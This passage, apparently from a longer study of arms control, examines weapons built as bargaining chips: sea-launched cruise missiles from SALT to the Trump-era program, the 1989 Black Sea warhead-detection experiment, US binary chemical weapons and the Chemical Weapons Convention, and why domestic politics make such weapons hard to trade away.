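By early 1975 the missile had worked as a bargaining chip in one sense, because Moscow was deeply worried about it. But Moscow believed it had already dealt with part of the problem at Vladivostok in November 1974, when the two sides agreed to count long-range missiles carried by bombers. The Americans then said the agreement covered only ballistic missiles. Huisken sides with the Soviets, since the United States had no plans for a bomber-launched ballistic missile and was developing a cruise missile. He thinks Soviet resentment over the American interpretation was a major reason for the delay in SALT II.

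Kissinger went to Moscow in January 1976 to break the deadlock. The Soviets proposed a ban on land- and sea-launched cruise missiles with ranges above 600 kilometers. In return, they offered to lower the ceiling on each side's missiles and bombers from 2,400 to about 2,200. They also reportedly offered not to equip their new Backfire bomber for refueling in the air, which would have made the bomber harder to use against the United States.

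Kissinger asked to keep long-range missiles on 25 surface ships, with ten launchers on each, and the Soviets refused. He seems to have accepted most of their package anyway, subject to approval in Washington. The Defense Department and others objected. In February the administration proposed leaving both cruise missiles and the Backfire for a later treaty, but the Soviets rejected the proposal.

This was probably the best opportunity to trade the weapon. The Navy's missile made its first successful underwater launches in February 1976, so a ban would have stopped it years before deployment. Checking the ban would have been difficult, because a missile can fly a short distance in a test and much farther in a war. But Washington turned the package down mainly because the missile had become too valuable to trade. NATO allies wanted a version for Europe, and Senator Henry Jackson and his supporters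 opposed any limits while the Soviets kept their large ICBMs. The trade failed on the fourth premise, that the builder will give the weapon up, before the two sides had to settle how to verify a ban.

The Soviets were meanwhile developing new cruise missiles. In February 1979 American officials revealed that the Soviets had tested one from a Backfire bomber over about 750 miles. Huisken dates the Soviet decision to develop them to 1975 or 1976. He found no sign that American officials had considered what would happen once both countries had such weapons, even though many Americans live in coastal cities and the United States had been cutting its air defenses.

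President Carter's cancellation of the B-1 bomber in 1977 is a related case of unilateral restraint. Critics complained that he should have traded it in SALT. The Soviets made no concession in return and were not reassured, because the United States planned instead to arm its older bombers with cruise missiles, which worried the Soviets more than the B-1 did. The case is therefore weak evidence against restraint.

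SALT II dealt with sea- and ground-launched cruise missiles in a protocol, a short agreement attached to the treaty. The protocol banned deploying those with ranges above 600 kilometers until the end of 1981 but allowed both sides to keep testing them. The Soviets had wanted the ban in the treaty itself, which was to last until 1985. The US Navy did not begin deploying nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles until 1984, so the protocol constrained it very little.

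### Why nobody could count them

The American Tomahawk missile was about 20 feet long and 21 inches wide, so that it would fit in an ordinary torpedo tube. The Navy planned to put two or three nuclear Tomahawks on each attack submarine, but Soviet planners could not rule out a full load of more than 20. With nearly 100 submarines, the Navy's plan meant 200 to 300 missiles, while full loads would have meant about 2,000. An inspector could count every submarine and torpedo tube and still not know which number was right.

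The missile also came in several versions, and neither its appearance nor its test flights reliably revealed its range or warhead type. Both sides could have limited all SLCMs, whatever their warhead, but the Navy would then have had to give up conventional missiles, which it wanted more than the nuclear ones.

Lempert (1989), in *Cruise Missile Arms Control*, considered the sea-launched cruise missile's lack of a dedicated launcher a more fundamental problem than its appearance. An ICBM silo has no other use, but the ships and submarines that carry cruise missiles also hunt submarines, protect convoys and do much else, so a government can't accept tight limits on them just to limit one weapon.

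The US Navy also refused to let Soviet inspectors aboard. Its policy was neither to confirm nor to deny that any ship carried nuclear weapons, partly because many foreign ports objected to them. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Fetter and von Hippel 1990) suggests that the United States was also reluctant because it was ahead in these missiles and felt no urgency about limiting them. Verification was difficult, but the difficulty also gave Washington a convenient reason not to negotiate.

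### A warhead off Yalta

At the December 1987 summit the United States had agreed to joint experiments on verifying SLCM limits, but it had not carried out any. The Soviet Academy of Sciences and an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, organized their own. On 5 July 1989, American and Soviet scientists tried to detect a nuclear warhead aboard the *Slava*, a Soviet cruiser anchored off Yalta in the Black Sea.

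The US government opposed the experiment. Thomas Cochran, who led the American team, writes in *Black Sea Experiment Only a Start* (1989) that the Navy feared the experiment would set a precedent for Soviet visits to American warships. Some Soviet officials were also unhappy. In *The Black Sea Experiment* (2011), Cochran reports that Gorbachev ordered the military to provide the warhead over the strenuous objections of a senior weapons designer.

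The *Slava* had 16 launch tubes, and the Soviet navy had emptied all but one. The scientists were looking for two kinds of radiation. Uranium and plutonium give off gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a precise detector can distinguish a warhead from other radioactive material. Plutonium also emits neutrons, which can be detected from farther away. The scientists carried out seven experiments, of which these were the most informative:

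| Detector | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American gamma-ray detector | On the launch tube, about 0.7 meters from the warhead | Identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239 |
| Soviet neutron detector on a helicopter | About 30 meters from the ship | Clearly detected the warhead |
| Soviet neutron detector on a second helicopter | About 76 meters from the ship | Just detected the warhead |
| Soviet gamma-ray detector on a vessel alongside | Passing the ship | Failed to detect the warhead |
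| Soviet gamma-ray telescope | On shore | Failed to detect the warhead |

A KGB officer was supposed to limit the Americans to ten minutes of measurement, but they stretched this to 24 by adding time for setup and calibration. Their detector recorded 393 gamma rays per second on the loaded launch tube, 36 on the empty one beside it and 11 on the deck. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990) estimated in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* that the detector could have identified the uranium and plutonium from about four meters away.

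The helicopters could detect neutrons from much farther away, but the signal faded quickly with distance. Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues (1990), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, counted a detection only if the neutron count rose well above normal variations in the background. At 30 meters the detector picked up 6.9 neutrons per second above background, against a threshold of 2.5, but at 76 meters it picked up only 2.9, against a threshold of 2.7.

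The Soviet navy had been using this system for a decade. Belyaev and colleagues reported that it had detected nuclear weapons on American ships in the Mediterranean in 1978 and 1979, including the aircraft carrier *America*. The US Navy's policy of silence about which ships carried nuclear weapons may therefore have been less effective at keeping that information from Moscow than from foreign ports.

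The warhead on the *Slava* was easy to detect because the scientists knew where it was and it sat in an unshielded launcher above the deck. A navy trying to cheat could shield its warheads or leave them on land until a crisis. The two teams agreed that shielded warheads and those stored near nuclear reactors would be extremely difficult to detect. The experiment did not include a submarine, where the counting problem was worst.

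Cochran proposed that inspectors put tamper-evident seals on missile containers and launchers, check for warheads at sites on shore, and make surprise visits to ships with radiation detectors. He argued that a complete ban would be easier to check than a numerical limit, as it had been in the INF Treaty. Such a ban might have worked for surface ships, provided their navies let inspectors aboard.

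Fetter and colleagues concluded that the measurements revealed no detailed information about the warhead's design, but Cochran later reported that Russian weapons laboratories disputed this. He also heard that scientists at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, had worked out the warhead's general type by comparing the results with American designs. He didn't think this harmed Soviet security. Still, the comparison is an example of the risk that Coe and Vaynman saw in inspections.

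### A promise in START and a withdrawal without a treaty

Sea-launched cruise missiles (SLCMs) were a major obstacle in the START talks until September 1989, when American and Soviet officials meeting in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, agreed to set the issue aside. When the two governments signed START I in 1991, they dealt with these missiles in separate political declarations. Each side said it would deploy no more than 880 nuclear SLCMs with ranges above 600 kilometers and would tell the other its plans every year. The declarations were not legally binding and did not provide for inspections.

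The United States had by then turned down several opportunities to go further. Nitze had proposed eliminating all short-range naval nuclear weapons along with the long-range cruise missiles. Soviet general Nikolai Chervov had suggested that Moscow would eliminate its nuclear cruise missiles if Washington did the same. The US Navy opposed both ideas.

After the experiment, Cochran told General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that the Soviets seemed ready to store such weapons on land if the Americans did the same. Powell replied in December 1989 that the change would not fit the way the Navy operated, that putting the weapons back on ships in a crisis could alarm the other side, and that nobody had found an effective way to verify the arrangement.

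Less than two years later, on 27 September 1991, President Bush nevertheless announced that the Navy would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons, including the nuclear Tomahawks, and put them in storage. The same set of unilateral steps ended the plan to put MX missiles on trains. On 5 October Gorbachev promised to remove similar weapons from Soviet ships and submarines and to destroy some of them. Both sides carried out their pledges over about two years, without a treaty or joint verification.

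This is one of the better examples of the reciprocal restraint that Hayes had recommended. It also fits Coe and Vaynman's argument that states can limit a minor weapon even when they monitor it poorly. By late 1991 the Soviet Union was falling apart, and a few hidden cruise missiles would not have changed much. The US Navy also kept its conventional Tomahawks, which it used far more. In Arms Control Wonk, Michael Krepon observes that major powers had found little use for nuclear cruise missiles, while conventional ones were very useful.

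Bush did not make his withdrawal conditional on a Soviet one, and Moscow had been willing to discuss such an exchange years earlier. Both facts weaken the argument a defender of bargaining chips could make, that Washington got something for the weapon because Moscow withdrew its own. The lack of verification also left lasting uncertainty. Cochran wrote in 2011 that Russia had not deployed its nuclear SLCMs for 20 years but might still have kept some available. He thought earlier inspections would have given each side more confidence in the other's later declarations.

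The United States decided to retire its remaining nuclear Tomahawks in 2010, on the Navy's recommendation. It did not ask Russia for anything in return.

### A new missile with the same problem

Eight years later the Trump administration's Nuclear Posture Review proposed a new nuclear SLCM, partly as leverage. Russia had many more short-range nuclear weapons than the United States, and the administration suggested that the missile might persuade Moscow to negotiate over them, as it believed US missile deployments in Europe had done before the INF Treaty. The review said Washington might reconsider the program if Russia reduced those weapons, returned to compliance with its arms control obligations and stopped other destabilizing behavior.

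The terms were vague, and Russia had reason to wait. The Biden administration tried to cancel the missile in 2022 without a Russian concession. Congress kept funding it, and a December 2023 defense law required the Navy to have it in service by 2034. A budget law in July 2025 added $2 billion to speed up the work. Congress has therefore made the threat to build the missile more credible, but it has made it harder for a president to offer to stop.

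Cooper wants the United States to continue the program as leverage over both Russia and China. Because the missile won't be ready for years, he also suggests studying whether the Navy could put nuclear warheads on some of its existing Tomahawks in the meantime. That might give Washington something to trade sooner, but Russia and China would have to wonder which of the Navy's many conventional-looking missiles were nuclear.

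The equal limits in his proposed treaty would have to be verifiable and would cover all nuclear weapons that each country has deployed or could deploy quickly. The three governments would therefore have to count nuclear missiles at sea, and the Navy would have to decide whether to let Russian and Chinese inspectors aboard its ships.

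## Binary chemical weapons and the chemical weapons ban

Verifying a ban on chemical weapons looks even harder than counting missiles at sea. Nerve gas came out of German pesticide research in the 1930s, and civilian chemical plants handle some of the same ingredients. Even so, the United States and Russia signed a worldwide ban in January 1993. For years, supporters of the binary nerve gas shell, a new American weapon, had argued that Moscow would accept a ban only if the United States started making chemical weapons again.

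The Association of the United States Army, a private group that lobbies for the Army, argued in *The "Moral High Ground" of Chemical Weapons Has Been A Loser* (1986) that 17 years without production had been "counterproductive". It said that only a restored American stockpile offered "promise of stimulating the arms control process".

### Restraint that Moscow did not copy

Nixon stopped the production of chemical weapons in 1969 and promised not to use them first, but he kept the existing stockpile. He also gave up biological weapons altogether. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1987), that decision helped bring about the 1972 treaty banning them. The treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly went on developing biological weapons after signing it, as Yeltsin admitted in 1992.

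Reagan's officials said that the Soviet Union had also kept making chemical weapons in "massive" amounts. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised several administrations, told senators in May 1982 that nobody knew whether this was true, or even which country had the larger stockpile. His testimony appears in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Binary Chemical Weapons* (1983). The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Chemical Warfare* (1983) that most of the arguments in the debate did not rest on empirical evidence.

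The officials were right that Moscow had not copied the American halt in production, since it did not announce its own until 1987. But they probably exaggerated the size of the Soviet stockpile. Hamm (1986), in *U.S. Chemical Weapons Are Needed to Deter Moscow's Poison Arsenal*, put the Soviet stockpile at ten times the American one. By 1990 the United States acknowledged about 25,000 tons and the Soviet Union about 50,000. American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet figure was too low, but Russia later declared only about 40,000 tons under the treaty.

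The American halt was also a weak test of restraint. The United States kept thousands of tons of nerve gas and mustard gas, and in 1973 the Army announced plans for its first binary weapons plant. Congress and then Presidents Ford and Carter repeatedly refused to fund it. One refusal, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Deterring Chemical War*, was meant to give the arms talks another year. When Ford's White House cut a standby plant from the 1978 budget, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld asked for the funding to be restored. He argued that it would send Moscow a "strong, but by no means provocative, signal" that the United States would rebuild its chemical forces if the talks failed.

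Meanwhile, the binary program made it harder for US officials to decide what they wanted from those talks. In the mid-1970s, National Security Council staff wrote that agencies disagreed about a chemical weapons treaty mainly because they disagreed about whether to build binary weapons.

### Two chemicals in one shell

An older, "unitary" shell contains finished nerve agent. A binary shell contains two less toxic chemicals in separate canisters. Firing the shell breaks the barrier between them, and they react to form nerve agent on the way to the target. The Army planned to store one canister away from the shell. As GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (1990) explains, this was meant to guard against terrorists and against accidental mixing in a factory, warehouse or truck.

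Meselson doubted that the Army needed the extra safety of binary weapons. He said that storing and moving the old weapons had never caused a serious accident, and that only 33 of the Army's many heavy nerve gas shells were leaking. The Army rated the nerve agent in all of those shells as fully serviceable. Binaries would be bulkier and heavier to ship, and soldiers would have to assemble them in the field. Nobody had fired the new shell with its real chemicals.

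Senator Jake Garn, who supported the program, agreed that the old shells were safe to store. He wanted binary weapons because they would be easier to transport in wartime. But most of the fighting would have been in Europe, where no NATO ally was willing to accept more chemical weapons in peacetime. The binary shell's military value was therefore modest, which made it easier to give up but also gave Moscow less reason to offer concessions for its removal.

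### Three tied votes

In January 1982 officials drafted a public statement, now in the Reagan Library, that described the new weapons as a deterrent and an "incentive" for Moscow to negotiate. Production would not begin for two years, and they wanted Reagan to stress that he had deliberately left time for talks. In a related planning paper, the CIA's *The U.S. Response to the Soviet Chemical Warfare Buildup*, officials hoped reporters would see the announcement as an effort to "prod the Soviets to negotiate a verifiable treaty". The plan was close to a conditional build-up, though it set no precise terms. In February Reagan certified to Congress that production was "essential to the national interest", as NZPA-Reuter reported.

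Congress was closely divided over binary weapons. In May 1982 the Senate voted 49 to 45 to set aside an amendment that would have moved money from producing them to protective equipment, according to Voteview. In June 1983 the House refused to fund the weapons. The Senate tied a month later, and Vice President George Bush broke the tie in favor of $130 million for bombs and shells, The Christian Science Monitor reported. In November the Senate tied again, 46 to 46, over $124 million, and Bush again voted for the program.

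Neither vote produced any weapons, because the first money for shells came in the 1986 budget. Bush broke a third tie on nerve gas in August 1986. The U.S. Senate lists seven tie-breaking votes from his eight years as vice president, including three on nerve gas, one on the MX missile and one on SDI.

Reagan first got money to produce binary weapons in 1985, after a commission led by the diplomat Walter Stoessel recommended them. Critics in the Senate complained that none of the commission's members had publicly opposed binaries and that four openly favored them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Chemical Weapons Urged by Reagan Panel*. In a message to Congress, Reagan (1985) called the program "an essential assist to our negotiating efforts".

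Congress attached conditions. Hamm lists three for the shell:

- The Pentagon had to report on tests of the Bigeye, a binary bomb.
- NATO had to adopt the modernization of American chemical weapons as a formal goal.
- NATO had to approve production of the shell.

Reagan also had to certify that a plan for destroying the old stockpile was ready.

NATO's defense ministers accepted the goal in May 1986, over objections from Denmark, Norway and the Netherlands, and Reagan certified in July that the alliance had done its part. In August the House voted 210 to 209 to block purchases until October 1987. Reagan approved final assembly of the shells in October 1987, and work at the Army's arsenal in Pine Bluff, Arkansas, resumed that December, according to Time.

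By then the United States had given up some of its existing leverage so that it could build new chemical weapons, partly as bargaining chips. Reagan had promised to withdraw American chemical weapons from Europe by 1992, and Congress had ordered the Army to destroy 90 percent of the old stockpile. The United States asked the Soviet Union for nothing in return for either step.

### The Bigeye bomb

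The shell was ready for production years before the Bigeye, a bomb the Navy was developing to hit targets far behind the front. In October 1983, between the first two tied votes, Representative Ed Bethune asked GAO to find out whether the Pentagon had deliberately hidden the bomb's test failures from Congress.

Test results did not improve much. GAO concluded in 1986 that the Bigeye was not ready for production. The Pentagon suspended the next round of tests after numerous failures among the first ten bombs, then resumed them in August 1987. According to GAO's *Bigeye Bomb* (1988), the bomb still had unsolved problems with internal pressure and reliability. The program's managers had disowned most of their reliability data because a former official had selected favorable results. Reagan had nevertheless certified in January 1988 that the Bigeye was in the national interest, which released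 $90 million for production facilities. In August 1989, GAO's *Bigeye Bomb* (1989) reported that the bomb had failed its standards for accuracy and overall reliability.

Soviet officials could read these reports. They may have worried that American engineers would eventually fix the Bigeye bomb, as they had worried about what Safeguard might become, but the bomb was not much of a threat in the years when Moscow changed its position. Hamm pointed out that the bomb's problems did not affect the artillery shell, which was therefore the better bargaining chip.

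### What Moscow accepted, and when

Forty countries held the main talks on chemical weapons in Geneva. The United States and the Soviet Union had also negotiated separately from 1977 to 1980. American officials blamed the end of those negotiations on Soviet resistance to inspections, while the Federation of American Scientists wrote that Reagan's administration had let the talks lapse.

In April 1984 Bush presented an American draft treaty in Geneva. Its most striking feature was the challenge inspection, which let any member demand that international inspectors visit a suspicious site at short notice. The host country could not refuse. According to the Federation, some American officials supported this provision because they were confident Moscow would reject it. Critics had suspected the same motive behind the zero option for missiles in Europe.

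The dates show how Soviet concessions lined up with the American program.

| Date | American program | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| November 1983 | Bush breaks a second tie in the Senate | |
| February 1984 | | Accepts inspectors at the sites where countries destroy their stockpiles |
| 1985 | Congress approves the first money for shells, with conditions | |
| January 1986 | | Accepts inspections to confirm the elimination of weapons plants |
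| August 1986 | The House votes to block purchases until October 1987 | |
| November 1986 | | Accepts inspections of the civilian chemical industry |
| February 1987 | | Agrees to declare all stockpiles and their locations at the start |
| Spring 1987 | | Announces a halt in production |
| August 1987 | | Accepts challenge inspections with no right of refusal |
| December 1987 | Production begins | |

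Moscow had therefore accepted the main American demands on inspection before the Army made any binary shells for its stockpile. A defender of bargaining chips can reasonably reply that a threat is meant to work before it is carried out. The timing gives this some support, because three of the concessions came between November 1986 and August 1987, when Soviet officials could see that American production might start in October 1987. Moscow had also wanted the treaty to require countries to destroy binaries before other chemical weapons, so it was concerned about binaries in particular.

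But Moscow dropped that demand in 1987, before American production began. It also stopped its own production without getting an American promise to hold back. If binaries had been its main worry, offering the halt in exchange for such a promise would have made more sense. Perhaps Gorbachev hoped the gesture would persuade Congress to cancel the program, since the House had been so evenly split. If so, the gesture failed, but the Soviet Union kept negotiating.

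The better explanation is Gorbachev's wider change of policy. In September 1986 the Soviet Union agreed at a conference in Stockholm to let foreign inspectors observe its military exercises, and in 1987 it accepted inspections under the INF Treaty. Neither negotiation involved binary weapons. The Federation also thought the American "stick" was probably irrelevant, and linked the Soviet concessions to new thinking in Moscow about military doctrine and secrecy. The Federation opposed binaries, which gave it a reason to favor this explanation, but the Soviet concessions in three separate negotiations support it.

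In October 1987, Soviet officials invited negotiators to Shikhany, a chemical weapons base on the Volga, and showed them 19 types of munitions. NZPA-AFP's *Display of Soviet chemical weapons* reports that General Anatoly Kuntsevich said Moscow had stopped production because other countries kept complaining that it was hiding something, and its secrecy was hindering a treaty. The same article reports that Richard Butler, the Australian ambassador to the talks, thought Moscow was giving up its arsenal largely because it was becoming obsolete. Neither man mentioned American binaries, but a Soviet general would have been unlikely to tell reporters that American pressure had worked.

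The threat of production may have added something to these other reasons, but it is much harder to find anything that production itself achieved. The hardest questions still open at the end of 1987 included how to protect military secrets during inspections and what to do about France, which had announced plans to make its own binary weapons and wanted to keep and even enlarge its stockpile while the superpowers reduced theirs. American binary shells could not solve either problem, and they made it harder to ask France to hold back.

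### Giving up the binaries

Bush was slow to give up the weapons after he became president. In 1989 his administration wanted the right to keep making binaries even after signing a treaty. It also wanted to keep about 2 percent of the American stockpile until every country able to make chemical weapons had joined the treaty.

On 1 June 1990 Bush and Gorbachev agreed to stop producing chemical weapons and to reduce their stockpiles to 5,000 tons each by the end of 2002. American experts would also advise the Soviet Union on how to destroy its weapons safely. Dick Cheney, the secretary of defense, then withdrew a request for about $140 million for new shells and bombs and prepared to mothball the factories. This looks like the trade that supporters of binaries had promised, because the Soviet Union would have had to destroy far more than the United States.

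But the United States was giving up very little. A Senate aide said in the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Prepares to Halt All Chemical Weapons Output* that Congress would almost certainly have cancelled the programs if Cheney had not. The company that made the shell's canisters was behind schedule, and a new chemical plant at Pine Bluff was about ten months late. GAO warned that the Army might not be able to buy enough of one ingredient to run the plant. The Soviets had already stopped production and wanted to get rid of their stockpile.

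The 1990 agreement never took effect, but its main purpose, according to GAO's *Arms Control*, was to help the talks in Geneva. In May 1991 Bush went further, promising that the United States would not use chemical weapons even in retaliation once a treaty was in force, and dropping the demand to keep 2 percent. Iraq's use of poison gas against Iran and, in 1988, against its own Kurdish citizens at Halabja had given governments another reason to finish the treaty. In an oral history for the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training, Allen Holmes, a lead American negotiator, remembered his Soviet colleagues as surprisingly cooperative.

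The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in April 1997. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it required the United States to destroy at least 201,728 binary shells within two years. Washington gave up the binary shell under an agreement with Moscow, unlike the MX and SDI. The shell had few defenders left by then, and the Army had never found a place for it in Europe.

### The Soviet binary program

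At Shikhany, Kuntsevich had assured his visitors that the Soviet Union had no other types of chemical weapon. Some of the Western experts rightly doubted him. In September 1992 Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet program, revealed in the newspaper Moscow News that the program had secretly developed a new family of nerve agents, including binary versions, and had continued this work after Gorbachev announced the halt. Mirzayanov later wrote that Kuntsevich was among those who received a secret Lenin Prize in 1991 for the binary work. The Russian authorities arrested Mirzayanov for revealing state secrets but dropped the case in 1994.

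His account weakens both sides' arguments. Advocates of restraint cannot treat the Soviet halt of 1987 as complete, and advocates of binaries have to explain why American production, if it had so much influence in Moscow, did not end the secret work. The Soviet program had begun in the 1970s, while Congress was still refusing to pay for American binaries, so it was not simply a response to American production.

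Inspectors are more likely to catch a large violation than a small one. French officials put the smallest stockpile useful in a war at about 1,000 tons of agent, which would be hard to make and hide. A country can hide far smaller amounts in a laboratory. In September 2017 the convention's inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared. Six months later, a nerve agent of the kind Mirzayanov had described poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in the English city of Salisbury.

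## Why weapons built as bargaining chips are hard to give up

The bargaining-chip argument depends on a government being as willing to give up a weapon late in a program as it was at the start, but running the program tends to make it less willing. The United States gave up its binary shells when hardly anyone still wanted them, while other weapons that American officials called bargaining chips had gained powerful supporters by the time a trade was possible.

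Bresler and Gray (1977) devoted an academic article, *The bargaining chip and SALT*, to the tactic. Garthoff cited it a year later in *Salt I* and warned that pursuing bargaining chips can also add to arms competition. In *Politics over Promise*, the Harvard analyst Steven Miller (1984) argued more broadly that domestic politics had held back arms control as much as any other obstacle.

Hayes traced the difficulty of giving up a bargaining chip to what a government must do to make it believable. The government has to pay for research and testing, continue the program and explain in public why the country needs the weapon. Each completed stage gives officers, officials and contractors an achievement to protect, and the public explanations persuade legislators and scholars who had no part in the bargaining plan. The same can happen with old weapons. Officials who defend an aging bomber as leverage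 look for new uses for it, and may find so many that nobody can retire it.

### Missions and contracts

Miller argues that the Pentagon's job is to make the country safer by providing weapons and military options, while arms control tries to do so by removing them. Few offices in the Pentagon therefore gain from trading a weapon away. When a weapon arrives without a clear purpose, Pentagon offices have good reason to find one.

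According to the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, James Schlesinger knew that his time as defense secretary would be short, so he set out to adapt the strategic weapons already in development to his own doctrine, even when he thought they cost too much.

The sea-launched cruise missile changed more. The Pentagon had expected to end the program after a year, but according to Huisken, the missile soon acquired strategic, theater and tactical roles. By December 1982, the United States planned to buy more than 8,500 long-range cruise missiles, The Christian Science Monitor reported. Trading the sea-launched missile away by then would have left gaps in the plans of several services, while in 1972 it would have meant giving up a research project.

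People who benefit from a weapon's contracts also have a reason to oppose giving it up. *The Purposes of Arms Control* discusses the argument that arms manufacturers lobby for policies that justify buying more weapons. Cancelling a weapon in exchange for a Soviet concession would benefit the whole country a little, but it would eliminate jobs in particular districts, whose representatives vote on the budget.

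The evidence that contracts block treaties is fairly weak. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz observe in *The Ratification Premium* that few interest groups get involved in arms control, and that those that do tend to be ideological. Contracts failed to save the Safeguard site at Grand Forks or the second 50 MX missiles. Contracts probably do more to get a program through an ordinary budget vote than to stop a president who has a good treaty.

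### A price that rises with progress

Legislators often treat money already spent on a weapon as a reason to continue. Economists call this the sunk-cost fallacy, because the money is gone however legislators vote. But even a government that ignores past spending can become less willing to trade the weapon away, because each year of work reduces the cost of finishing it.

Suppose a weapon costs $10 billion to build and its military uses are worth $6 billion to its owner, ignoring operating costs.

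| Stage | Left to spend | Value when finished | Smallest concession worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before work starts | $10 billion | $6 billion | None, since cancelling saves $4 billion |
| Halfway | $5 billion | $6 billion | $1 billion |
| Finished | Nothing | $6 billion | $6 billion |

At the start, the owner would be better off cancelling the weapon, even with nothing in return. Halfway through, a concession worth $3 billion would still be enough to make giving it up worthwhile, but not once the weapon is finished. If tests go well and the weapon turns out to be worth $8 billion, the owner would need an even larger concession. The trade in the earlier game failed in the same way, when country A came to value its weapon more.

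Operating costs can bring the price back down. The United States closed the finished Safeguard site because, as Woolf notes, it was not cost-effective.

Slow negotiations give a weapons program time to advance. Miller estimated that each new administration took about a year to get ready to bargain and that elections could disrupt another year, so up to two years in every four might be bad for arms control. SALT II took seven years under three presidents. Some of its hardest issues, including cruise missiles and the Soviet Backfire bomber, were not yet at issue when the talks began.

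Negotiators may also ask for more once they have a promising weapon. A former SALT participant wrote in The Christian Science Monitor that the two sides could have agreed in SALT II to build no new land-based missiles with multiple warheads. This would have ended the MX, but the Carter administration declined. As the writer understood them, Reagan's later terms required the Soviets to cut their land-based missiles by two-thirds while the United States kept improving its bombers and cruise missiles.

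Cooper describes how the United States and the Soviet Union switched positions on a nuclear freeze as their relative strength changed. Johnson wanted a freeze while the United States was ahead, and Moscow refused. By the early 1980s, the Soviet Union had the larger arsenal, feared falling behind in missile defense, and favored a freeze. Reagan wanted equal reductions that left missile defense alone, much as Moscow had proposed to Johnson. Cooper uses the reversal to show how much leverage matters, but it also suggests that a government whose build-up succeeds may reject the deal it originally wanted.

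Allies can also make a weapon harder to give up. Once a government has told them that a weapon protects them, trading it away can look like abandonment. Thatcher, for example, was uneasy in 1987 about giving up shorter-range missiles. Cooper wants Washington to warn Moscow and Beijing that an uncontrolled arms race could shake allies' confidence in American protection and lead some of them to seek nuclear weapons. The warning might work, but if allies come to judge American protection by the new American weapons, Washington will find it harder to trade those weapons away.

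### Paying for a treaty with other weapons

A president who wants a treaty also has to bargain at home, often by agreeing to new weapons. Miller wrote that critics inside the government usually had to be given something in return for their public support. In the Senate, 34 members can block a treaty, so a president may have to support military programs that important senators want.

President John F. Kennedy wanted to ban all nuclear tests. In 1963 he settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which allowed tests underground, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a complete ban and he doubted the Senate would approve one without their support. Even the limited treaty came with four "safeguards" that the Chiefs wanted. The United States would test extensively underground, maintain strong weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume testing in the atmosphere, and improve its ability to detect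 Soviet tests. Miller judged that the treaty protected the environment but did not greatly constrain the superpowers' weapons programs.

In 1972 Laird and the Joint Chiefs made new weapons a fairly explicit condition of their support for SALT I. Nixon agreed to invest in the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber and to increase other defense spending, according to Kreps and colleagues. The Senate then approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2. Nixon conceded little. He had asked for more Trident money before the agreements were finished, and Kissinger later said the administration was "determined to do anyway" what it had agreed to.

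Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* reports that the administration then wanted new weapons as "bargaining chips" for the next round of talks with Moscow, and that Nixon's budget included $1.3 billion to speed up work on Trident. But Nixon had already promised Trident to the Chiefs in return for their support, so he could hardly offer to cancel it.

Kreps and colleagues argue that presidents with a reputation as doves have to pay more for a treaty. In their model, a politician's payoff is

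(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *r*)

Here *m* is the share of national resources the country spends on its military, and *r* is the share its rival spends. The first part of the formula is what remains for other purposes. The second is the country's share of what the two states are disputing, multiplied by *g*, which measures how much the politician cares about that share. Hawks have a higher *g* than doves.

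Suppose the country spends 15 percent, its rival spends 10 percent, and a treaty would cut each figure by five points. If *g* is 0.4 for a dove and 0.9 for a hawk, their payoffs are:

| | No treaty | Treaty, and the rival complies | Treaty, and the rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | 1.09 | 1.17 | 1.10 |
| Hawk | 1.39 | 1.50 | 1.35 |

A dovish president gains from the treaty even if the rival cheats, so a senator learns nothing about the rival's intentions from the president's signature. A hawk gains only if the rival complies, so a well-informed hawk's endorsement is useful evidence of those intentions. It can still be useful evidence if the president gave the hawk something in return for it.

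For example, suppose the hawk belongs to the other party and would gain 0.13 from denying the president a victory. Winning the hawk's support would take a concession worth slightly more than 0.02 if the rival is going to comply, but more than 0.17 if the rival is going to cheat. The concession is usually military spending that the treaty does not limit, so the treaty reduces the country's total military effort by less than its headline numbers.

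Carter faced this problem with SALT II. Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat with a strong reputation on defense, asked for the defense budget to grow by at least 4 to 5 percent after inflation, instead of the 3 percent Carter had requested. On 12 December 1979, the day NATO approved its new missiles, Carter announced an increase of about 4 percent. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month, leaving Carter with a larger defense budget request but no ratified treaty.

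The sums were larger for New START, which the United States and Russia signed in April 2010. President Barack Obama needed at least nine Republican votes in the Senate, and his officials had at least 30 exchanges with Jon Kyl, the second-ranking Republican. In May the administration promised $80 billion over ten years for nuclear warheads and the facilities that support them. The same plan included another $100 billion for missiles, submarines and bombers, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

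The Moscow Times' *U.S. Senator Sets Terms for Backing New START* (2010) reported that in August Kyl denied setting a price but said the commitment he wanted could cost up to $10 billion more. After Republicans gained seats in the November elections, the administration raised the figure for warheads to about $85 billion, but Kyl still withdrew his support. Obama kept the offer and won over another Republican, Bob Corker. The Senate approved the treaty 71 to 26 after more than 20 hearings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020).

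The United States would have had to maintain and replace aging weapons even without the treaty, so most of the $185 billion was probably not the price of the treaty. The clearest measure of that price is the roughly $5 billion the administration added while seeking votes. Kyl still considered the rest part of the bargain. In a speech in the Congressional Record's *New START Treaty* (2011), he called modernization and missile defense "closely tied" to the Senate's support.

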